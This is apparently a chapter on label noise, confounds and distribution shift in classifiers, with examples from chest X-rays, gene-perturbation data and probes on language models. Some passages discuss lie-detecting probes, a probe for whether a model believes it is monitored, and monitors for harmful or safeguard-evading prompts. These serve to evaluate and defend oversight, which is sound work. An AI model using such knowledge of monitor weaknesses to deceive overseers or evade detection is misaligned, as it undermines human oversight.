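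*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested whether this works on about half a million simulated datasets. Each had four diagnostic tests, and the first two tended to make the same errors on people with the disease. The model that assumes independent errors typically overestimated the share of sick people that these two tests detected, with a median error of 9 percentage points. Three standard checks identified the correct pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 50% to 65%. As the four-source example above shows, this can happen because the second pair's ordinary agreement looks excessive once the model has overestimated the first pair's accuracy.

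### Rules that read what the classifier can't

Google has many sources of information that are too slow, expensive or private to use in a deployed classifier, such as web crawls, large internal models and monthly statistics. In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) applied data programming by writing labelling rules that use these sources, then training classifiers that read only what is available in deployment. One task was to find content about a certain topic, and the other was to find content about a category of products. The table gives each F1 score as a percentage of the score of a classifier trained on hand-labelled items, 11,000 for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task.

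| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled training items | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Labelling rules | 10 | 8 |
| Classifier, only rules that could run in deployment | 86.1% | 62.5% |
| Classifier, all rules with equal weights | 109.0% | 103.2% |
| Classifier, all rules with estimated weights | 117.5% | 105.2% |
| The combined votes themselves | 93.9% | 102.7% |
| Hand labels needed to match the classifier | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |

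Adding the rules that couldn't run in deployment improved F1 by an average of 52%. Part of this gain may come from having more rules rather than better information, because the comparison without them used only simple pattern-matching rules. Weighting the rules by their estimated accuracies instead of equally improved F1 by only 4.8% on average. In these tasks, the choice of label sources mattered much more than their weights.

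The classifiers also outperformed the combined votes. The proof in *Data Programming* assumes that the input adds no information about the true label once the votes are known. Under that assumption, the classifiers could do better only if the votes were poorly weighted. More likely, the classifiers learned useful cues that the rules didn't cover.

A third task was to detect certain events as they happened. None of its 140 rules could run in real time, so the classifier never had access to the rules' inputs. The classifier identified 58% more events than one trained on labels that were positive whenever any rule voted positive. The engineers also discovered some poor sources from the estimated accuracies.

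Snorkel DryBell assumes that rules make independent errors, although rules that use the same internal model could easily share its mistakes. For the topic and product tasks, Bach and colleagues had test sets of 11,000 and 13,000 hand-labelled items, so shared mistakes would have lowered the scores in the table. A developer without a hand-labelled test set wouldn't have this check.

### Training against the worst case

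One defence is to avoid treating agreement between label sources as independent evidence. *Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) gives the example of obesity and high blood pressure as signs of diabetes. Both are informative, but they often occur together, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to. A classifier trained on them may learn to detect obesity instead of diabetes.

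In adversarial label learning, an expert sets an upper limit on each source's error rate. The training program considers every possible labelling of the data that respects all of these limits, and finds the one on which the current classifier does worst. It adjusts the classifier to do better on that labelling, then repeats the search. With pⱼ as the classifier's probability that case j is positive and yⱼ as the label, the program solves

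min over classifiers, max over allowed labellings, of the average of pⱼ(1 − yⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ)yⱼ.

If the experts' limits are correct, the true labels are among the allowed labellings, so the classifier's expected error on the training data can't be higher than this worst case.

Copies of a source have no influence in adversarial label learning. If a source is wrong in at most 30% of cases, the method allows only labellings that differ from the source's labels in at most 30% of cases, and a copy repeats the same limit. Arachie and Huang tested this on fetal heart rate recordings, with one good source and a growing number of copies of a bad one. The method's accuracy stayed roughly steady, while a classifier trained on the average vote got steadily worse.

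This protection can lower accuracy. In another experiment on the heart recordings, with three different sources, adversarial label learning was 80% accurate, compared with 94% for the average vote. One of the sources was 95% accurate by itself, and preparing for the worst case wasted much of that information. The method also depends on the experts' limits, which Arachie and Huang calculated from the correct labels in the main experiments. When they instead guessed 30% for every source, results on many tasks hardly changed, but accuracy on the heart recordings fell to 66%. If the limits are too strict, there may be no labelling that satisfies them. The method has to consider the whole training set at once, which makes it hard to use on millions of cases.

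### Language models as labellers

Developers now often use language models as labellers, but labels from several models may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the labellers with more accurate models may therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

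Random choice among the wrong answers is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more common than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one for a set of difficult science questions. It calculates how often two models should give the same wrong answer to a question from their error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to that question coincide. When labels have only two classes, two labellers that are both wrong always agree, so neither measure is quite right. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same cases.

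Forecasts of yes-or-no events are closer to this situation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, but this applies to people too.

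Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a vote. If 15 independent labellers were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

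The effect on estimated accuracy can be just as large. Suppose three language models label 100 conversations, of which 10 are honest role-play, and all three label every role-play conversation "lie". On the other 90, each model errs independently 10% of the time. Each model is then 81% accurate, but the three-source formula estimates its accuracy at 91%. A majority vote corrects most of the independent errors but leaves all the role-play errors. Adding a belief check as a fourth source could make this worse, because it would also label the role-play as lying. A rule that looks for a request for role-play in the user's message would disagree with the other sources on these cases, but a developer would have to suspect the problem before writing the rule.

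## Confounds: cues that go with the label in training

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the target. A classifier can't learn from training to distinguish a confound from real evidence, because both help it predict the label. In the earlier lie-detection example, the role-play was a confound that made labels wrong. A confound can also mislead a classifier when every label is correct, and the two problems need different checks.

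In the first route, the label source makes errors that depend on the cue. Suppose the labels come from radiologists' reports, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart in intensive-care patients, who have more urgent problems. Of 100 X-rays, 40 come from intensive care and show tubes and wires. Half of the patients in each group have an enlarged heart. The reports mention all 30 enlarged hearts outside intensive care but only 5 of the 20 inside it. A classifier that can detect both enlarged hearts and tubes learns to call an enlarged heart normal whenever the X-ray shows tubes. It agrees with 95 of the 100 labels but is right about only 80 of the hearts.

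In the second route, the labels are right, but a cue accompanies the target in the sample. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. It is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and 40 of those 50 patients already have a drain, compared with 5 of the other 50. A classifier that detects only drains is right in 40 + 45 = 85 cases, but it misses all 10 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who need help most urgently.

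Let C be the cue. In the first route, P(Ỹ | Y, C) differs from P(Ỹ | Y), so the label errors depend on the cue. In the second, Ỹ equals Y, but P(Y | C) differs from P(Y). A developer can detect the first problem by checking a random sample against trusted labels, which lowers the heart classifier's score from 95% to 80%. In the drain example, the trusted and proxy labels are identical, so the score stays at 85% and the developer has to score patients with and without a drain separately.

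### From a radiologist's report to a label

Chest X-rays labeled from written reports are the best-studied case. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) introduced one of the first large public collections, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The extended version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A program extracted its labels for 14 conditions from the reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody verified those labels image by image, and therefore repeats its main result on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

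Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, describe the extraction for a second collection, 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Their program has three stages:

1. It searches the summary of each report for mentions of a condition, using a list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Some rules for uncertainty run before the rules for negation, so that "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain instead of negative.
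3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and a negative one makes it negative. A condition that the summary doesn't mention gets a blank.

On 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, the program recognised uncertain mentions of pneumothorax with an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.17 for the NIH's program. These scores measure how well a program reads a report, not whether the report matches the image. Developers must then decide how to treat the uncertain labels. The Stanford collection has 15,658 uncertain labels for pneumonia and 4,576 positive ones, so how common pneumonia is in the training data depends mostly on that decision.

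### Where reports and images disagree

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared image labels with report labels on 500 Stanford cases. Five radiologists voted on each image without seeing the report, and another radiologist labelled the report summary without seeing the image. The average Cohen's kappa over eight labels (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain mentions were treated.

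| Condition | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Widening of the central chest | 223 | 5 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 11 | 65 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 13 |

Many of these disagreements are not mistakes in the report. The 223 cases probably arose because the instructions told the report reader to leave a general condition blank after marking a more specific one. For fluid around the lungs, the radiologist who wrote the report often knew the patient's earlier X-rays and could describe a small remainder that the five others didn't count as fluid. Reading the image alone is therefore a good way to check what is visible, but not always what the patient has.

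The enlarged hearts are the best evidence for the first route. Jain and colleagues explain that intensive-care patients have many X-rays in a row, and that radiologists don't consistently report an enlarged heart in them unless something important has changed. They also found that the odds of an image showing tubes or other devices were 0.28 times as high when the report mentioned atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, as when it didn't. They suggest that radiologists have little reason to mention atelectasis in patients with such devices. But this analysis didn't account for how often the images showed atelectasis, so a real difference between the patients could also explain the result. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether image classifiers learn these omissions, though a classifier could detect the tubes in the images.

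A few hundred trusted labels can correct much of the error in proxy labels. Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from the report, what an image classifier would find in the X-ray, then adjusted its output to match radiologists' readings of the images. The average F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the rule-based labels. But adjusting the rule-based labels to the same readings with a simple logistic regression raised their score to 0.65.

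### Chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a DenseNet, a standard type of image network, that had already been trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The team then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

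This gap doesn't prove that the network was detecting drains, since treated cases may also have more accurate labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports that classifiers gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays with a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

These networks are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which a drain appeared in 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without. They tested a DenseNet and two recent medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many medical images. They kept the foundation models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of them. The table gives the AUROC when drains appeared only in X-rays with a pneumothorax and when they appeared only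 in those without.

| Classifier and data | Drain agrees | Drain contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Stanford X-rays | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet, X-rays with outlined pneumothoraces | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedSigLIP, Stanford X-rays | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, Stanford X-rays | 0.898 | 0.642 |

An AUROC of 0.226 means that an X-ray with an untreated pneumothorax scored higher than one with a drain but no pneumothorax in only 23% of pairs. The second row shows that careful labels don't prevent this. However, Kina and Petersen skewed the training data on purpose, and each collection had only 100 test images. The drain labels for the Stanford X-rays were also proxy labels. They came from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, although the researchers kept only its most confident predictions.

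Kina and Petersen explain the result with probabilities. If half of the training cases are positive, the odds of a pneumothorax are 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without. Suppose the appearance of the lungs alone gives odds of 2 to 1. A classifier that fits the training data well multiplies the odds, giving 6 to 1 (86%) with a drain and 2 to 3 (40%) without. Both probabilities are correct for the training data, but 40% is too low for patients who haven't been treated yet.

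Their correction recalibrates the scores as if a pneumothorax were equally common with and without a drain, which gives 67% for both images in this example. It raised the DenseNet's AUROC on the contradictory Stanford cases from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have learned some real signs of a pneumothorax. But it lowered the AUROC on the other cases from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction overshot for MedSigLIP, whose AUROC became higher on the contradictory cases (0.87) than on the others (0.76). The correction also requires a person or another classifier to determine whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

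### Hospital marks

The cue can also be the hospital an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. One network learned to identify the hospital and was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One feature that revealed the hospital was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

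The labels were positive for pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting the label. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused this, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases from each hospital.

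| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network seemed in internal tests. The effect was similar when the NIH was the hospital with more pneumonia. The fall in the last column is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

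Differences in patients and in labelling probably both contributed to the difference in recorded pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia may really have been more common there. But the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each factor contributed.

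Training at a single hospital doesn't remove such cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

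### A lie detector that flagged fiction and code

Classifiers of a language model's behaviour have similar problems. In one audit, a researcher trained a probe on activations from Mistral-7B, an open language model, as the model produced true and false statements. The probe detected most lies, and it scored answers clearly differently when the researcher asked for a fact about a topic than when he asked for a lie. It also responded when the model invented answers to questions about things that don't exist.

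The probe had low specificity, meaning that it flagged a large share of honest answers. It flagged short stories that the user had requested, correct code and correct arithmetic. It did not flag a simple subtraction problem about dollars, but it flagged the same problem with an invented currency. It also flagged truthful answers that began with "No". The researcher concluded that the probe was detecting anything other than the recall of familiar facts. The audit used small sets of prompts, about 20 for fiction, so it is better evidence for the kinds of false alarm than for their rate.

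The training labels were right, but the honest examples were all plain facts, so any other kind of text was correlated with the "lie" label. When the researcher added fiction to the training data as honest examples, the probe stopped flagging stories but still flagged reasoning problems. Each type of harmless text may therefore need its own training examples.

The second route would lead to the first if a developer used this probe to label conversations for a text classifier. The probe would mislabel stories and code, and the new classifier would learn those errors, just as the earlier one learned the errors on role-play.

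### Word counts as a baseline

A probe that takes thousands of activations as input may still detect only certain words. To check this, researchers train a text-only baseline on the same labels, usually a logistic regression on word counts, with rare words given more weight. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the test provides no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond which words appear in the text.

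Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes that detect harmful requests with text-only baselines. The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. The probes, on four open models, had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt that they hadn't trained on. The best text-only baseline, which counted short sequences of letters, had an AUROC of 0.73.

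On a second set of prompts from other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the baseline 0.64. The probes' advantage had been at least 0.15 for every model, but it was now as little as 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only toxic and ordinary prompts would not have revealed the high rate of false positives. Tsatsos also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which word counts matched the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

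A probe that only ties with a word-count baseline may still use more than word counts, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. If it beats the baseline, it could still be detecting a topic or tone instead of the target, because word counts ignore word order and most of the context and so can miss both. A black-box classifier that reads transcripts needs the same comparison. It can use more of the text than a word counter can, but training doesn't force it to.

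### Tests for a confound

**A baseline that sees only the cue** shows how much of a score the cue could explain. If the cue appears in a share p of the positive cases and q of the negative ones, ranking cases by the cue alone gives

AUROC = (1 + p − q) / 2.

In the joint test set of Zech and colleagues, roughly 92% of the positive X-rays and 20% of the negative ones came from Mount Sinai. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.86. Because this baseline scores so high, the test can't show whether the network detects pneumonia or recognises the hospital. The network scored only 0.07 higher, but its results within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, show that it had learned something about pneumonia. For a lie detector, the developer can train a baseline on conversations with the model's final answer removed. If the baseline does as well as the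 full detector, the detector may have learned to recognise situations in which models lie rather than the lies themselves.

**Removing the cue** tests whether a trained classifier depends on it. A researcher built a probe to detect whether a language model believed someone was monitoring it, and the probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The random deletion is needed as a control because deleting any text changes the activations.

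The drop to 0.50 doesn't show whether the probe had detected the tag itself or the model's belief that it was being monitored. The tag was the model's only evidence about monitoring, so without it even a perfect probe of that belief would have fallen to 0.50. A good score after a cue is removed can also mislead, because the input may contain other versions of the same cue. In the NIH X-rays, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so covering the metal token would have done little to hide the hospital.

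**Matched pairs** keep the cue the same while the target varies. XSTest does this with alarming words, and the test sets of Kina and Petersen do something similar by including equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. A classifier that still separates the classes must be using something other than the matched cue, possibly another cue. For example, the text-only baseline scored 0.73 on XSTest, so the safe and unsafe prompts still differed in wording in ways that showed up in letter counts.

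Developers can match cases only on features that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that audits based on patient records miss subtle differences in how a machine acquired the image. An automatic search can sometimes find unrecorded features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared a high-error group with a low-error one. Chest drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method found no clear pattern in a collection of bone X-rays. A person also still has to look at the groups to work out what the cases in each have in common.

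**Shuffled control labels** test whether a classifier can score well on meaningless labels. The developer assigns labels at random, trains the same kind of classifier and tests it on held-out cases, where the AUROC should be about 0.5. If patients have several X-rays each, the developer can give all of a patient's images the same random label. A score well above 0.5 then shows that the classifier recognises patients who appear in both the training and test data.

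Control labels can also serve as a baseline for other measurements. Tsatsos found that the direction in a model's activations that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees after the model was trained further on another model's reasoning. Directions built from 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

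Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound, because it breaks the label's connection to both the cue and the target. A network that detects only chest drains would score about 0.5 on shuffled labels and far higher on the real ones, as would a network that detects pneumothorax.

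## What changes when the data shift

A classifier that recognises a pneumothorax by the presence of a chest drain works only as long as the two occur together in new patients as they did in the training data. A change in that relationship is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. The effect of a shift depends on what has changed.

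If X is the input, Y the target and Ỹ the proxy label, the probability of a training case is P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Ỹ | Y, X). Any of these factors can change by itself. A change in how common the target is affects both P(X) and P(Y | X) but not P(X | Y). In lie detection, for example, lies would become more or less common, but their distribution over inputs would stay the same.

| What changes | Example | Can a user notice without trusted labels? |
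|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A classifier trained on short prompts meets long ones | Yes, by comparing new inputs with the training inputs |
| How common the target is | Lies fall from half of all conversations to one in a hundred | Partly, because the share of flagged cases changes too |
| The relation between input and target | A new version of a model can open files, so "I can't open that file" is now a lie | No, because the text can look the same as before |
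| The relation between target and proxy label | A hospital adopts a report template that prints "pneumonia: none" for healthy patients | Sometimes, but only with access to the new reports |

The template would break the earlier script that searches reports for "pneumo", because healthy patients would now be labeled "abnormal" too. An image classifier trained on the old reports would still work, but it would seem to fail if the hospital tested it against the new labels, and retraining it on them would ruin it. The hospital would notice the jump in "abnormal" labels, but a subtler change in labels can be mistaken for a change in what they measure. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, which could suggest that it recognized fewer of them, but it identified more when asked.

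A change in the inputs is the easiest to notice, but it can still make a classifier much less accurate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One standard design scores every word or word fragment and averages the scores, so a harmful passage affects the average less in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful words score 4 each, all other words score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 100-word prompt containing the harmful words averages 1.5, but a 10,000-word prompt containing them averages −0.98.

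Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with designs that pick out the highest-scoring words or passages. This helped with long prompts, but good results across all their test sets also required more varied training data. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Multi-turn conversations and prompts designed to get around safeguards were still a problem.

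### One classifier at two base rates

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of conversations that contain a lie and 5% of honest conversations. If half of 10,000 conversations contain a lie, it flags 4,500 conversations with lies and 250 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95%. If only 1% contain a lie, it flags 90 conversations with lies and 495 honest ones, and its precision is 15%. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5% in both cases.

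With t for the share of lies caught, f for the share of honest conversations flagged and π for the share of conversations that contain a lie,

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

To regain 95% precision at the lower rate of lies while still catching 90% of them, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 2,000 honest conversations, instead of 1 in 20. Low false-alarm rates therefore matter most when the target is rare. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) scores its strongest classifiers only on how much they catch at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

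Base rates can differ widely in practice. Human annotators found a hallucination in 88% of one Llama model's answers when it turned structured data into text, 52% when it answered questions and 22% when it wrote summaries (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*). The classifier in the example would have a precision of 99% on the data-to-text task and 84% on the summaries.

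A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining. A score of 95% from a classifier trained on equal numbers of lies and honest conversations means odds of 19 to 1. If the real odds of a lie are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, the corrected odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. The correction doesn't change how the conversations are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same.

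The share of flagged conversations gives an estimate of the new base rate π, the share of conversations that contain a lie. The classifier flags a share 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) of all conversations, so if it flags 10%, π is about 6%. This estimate assumes that nothing else has changed. If unfamiliar inputs have raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%, the same 10% implies that π is only about 1.2%. Only trusted labels from the new data can distinguish these two cases.

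### Importance weighting

When only the inputs have changed, a developer can reweight the training cases so that they resemble the new data. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x),

which is how much more common its input is in use than in training. Suppose 90% of training prompts are short and 10% are long, but in use 30% are short and 70% are long. Short prompts get a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and long ones a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of short prompts and 40% of long ones, its error rate is 8.5% on the training mixture and 29.5% in use. The weighted average over the training mixture, 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 40%, is also 29.5%. The developer can use the weights in training as well, by multiplying each case's penalty by its weight.

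Computing the weights doesn't require labels. The developer can mix equal numbers of old and new inputs and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If this classifier gives an input a probability r of being new, that input's weight is r/(1 − r).

Importance weighting has two conditions:

1. A given input must have the same probability of each label in training and in use.
2. Every kind of input met in use must also occur in training.

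The second condition fails if the training data contains no long prompts, since weighting can't make up for missing cases. Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of their training data because including them would have raised training costs more than tenfold. Weighting also wastes data when long prompts are rare. In the example above, 10,000 weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as 2,000 cases drawn from the new mixture.

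Reweighting the training data by its text cannot correct a classifier when the relation between text and label has changed. Suppose 80% of the training conversations that begin with a certain excuse contain lies, but a new version of the model usually uses the same excuse honestly, and only 20% of its conversations that begin this way contain lies. A weight based on the text applies equally to the dishonest and honest conversations that begin with the excuse, so 80% of the weighted cases still contain lies. The classifier therefore still learns an 80% chance of lying, and the developer needs new labels to correct it.

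With proxy labels, the developer also has to check whether the labels were right about the inputs that have become more common. In the earlier example, a belief check and the classifier trained on it both treated honest role-play as lying. If role-play rises from 10 to 30 in every 100 conversations, the classifier still agrees with the belief check every time, but its accuracy on the target falls from 90% to 70%. Both conditions hold for the proxy label, so the weighting works as intended, but it triples the weight of the wrong labels.

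### Supervision drift in gene-perturbation data

Shoeibi and colleagues warn of supervision drift, a change in P(Ỹ | X). It can happen when the relation between the target and the input changes, when the relation between the proxy label and the target changes, or when the base rate changes. Detecting supervision drift therefore doesn't reveal its cause.

Shoeibi and colleagues used data from experiments with Cas13d, a tool that reduces the amount of chosen RNA molecules in cells. Each case is one of about 252,000 RNA transcripts, and the input is how abundant that transcript was in one cell line on one day. The label is the response in the cell line HEK293FT on day 7 minus the response on day 2. They computed this label once and used it in every test, so that only the inputs differed. The table shows the rank correlation between the label and a linear model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect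 ranking and 0 is no relation.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | Original labels | Stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.442 | 0.205 |
| K562 (another cell line), day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.399 | −0.205 |
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 7 | 0.008 | 0.064 |

With the original labels, the model worked almost as well when its training data came from another cell line, but failed completely on measurements taken five days later, on day 7. Two more flexible models also did badly on the day 7 measurements, with correlations of 0.056 and 0.139. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the relation between the inputs and the label changed over time.

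This conclusion is much weaker because the label is the day 7 measurement minus the day 2 measurement. Suppose two transcripts both have a true level of 5 on both days, but measurement error gives readings of 6 and 4 on day 2. Their labels are then −1 and +1. A high day 2 reading predicts a low label even though neither true level changed, while the day 7 readings are both 5, so they can't predict the label. The real data show the same pattern in HEK293FT, where the rank correlation between abundance and the label was −0.468 on day 2 and −0.001 on day 7.

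Random measurement error in HEK293FT can't explain why the model also transferred from K562, but the sequencing method might. According to the dataset titles in the paper's references, both day 2 datasets used mRNA sequencing and the day 7 dataset used total RNA sequencing. If mRNA sequencing gives higher readings for certain transcripts, those transcripts would have high readings in both cell lines on day 2 and low labels. The difference in sequencing method could therefore produce both the transfer between cell lines and the failure over time.

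Shoeibi and colleagues tried to rule out leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model through the labels. They recomputed the labels so that no test transcript contributed to its own label. They describe the pattern as unchanged, but with these stricter labels the linear model also failed to transfer between cell lines, so the contrast between a new cell line and a later time disappears. They also report no margins of error. The study shows that a good score in one or even two contexts doesn't guarantee a good score in another. It doesn't show that the passage of time changed the biology, or that proxy labels generally survive a change of cell line better than a change of date.

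The study also suggests a warning sign that can be checked without trusted labels. A developer who can still collect proxy labels in a new context can check whether each input feature has the same correlation with the proxy label as before. Larger changes in these correlations were associated with worse predictions, but the study had only six pairs of contexts, and the association was weak to moderate (correlations of −0.24 for the linear model and −0.48 for a random forest).

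### A labeller on unfamiliar data

A shift can also affect the labeller. In the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, the small model labelled data from the same source as its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the labeller has to label data unlike the data it was trained on.

In one experiment, a weak model trained on ordinary photographs labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and a student model learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than the weak model, so the performance gap recovered was negative. On uncorrupted photographs, the student was much more accurate than the weak model. A likely reason for the difference is that corruption makes the weak model's mistakes more systematic, and so easier for the student to learn.

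The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much to trust each one:

1. Train several weak models that differ only in their random starting points.
2. Train the student on the cases where all of them agree, using their average prediction as the label.
3. Use all the cases, and alternate between adjusting the student and adjusting the weight of each weak model, so that the weighted labels and the student's predictions move closer together.

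Without the second step, the student could reduce its loss by giving the most weight to whichever weak model resembled its own untrained guesses. In most runs, the most accurate weak model received the highest weight, although the program had no correct labels to check the weak models against.

The table gives accuracies for three kinds of natural shift and, in the last row, for ordinary photographs without a shift.

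| Data to label | Weak model | Student of one weak model | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, RAVEN | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
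| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

RAVEN did best in all three shifted settings, but on average it recovered only 16.1% of the gap, compared with 10.4% for equal weights. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% gain. The student with correct labels was still about 30 points more accurate on average. RAVEN came closer on text. When a small Llama model rated product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, its student's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.1%, compared with 72.2% for a student with correct labels.

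RAVEN can only choose between weak models that disagree. If they all make the same mistake on an example, the agreement step treats it as easy, so the student trains on it first. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that models with different random starting points may be less diverse than human annotators. RAVEN also did best when they used weak models with different designs or different training data, although the recovered gap was then only about 10%.

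### Radio signals and people behind walls

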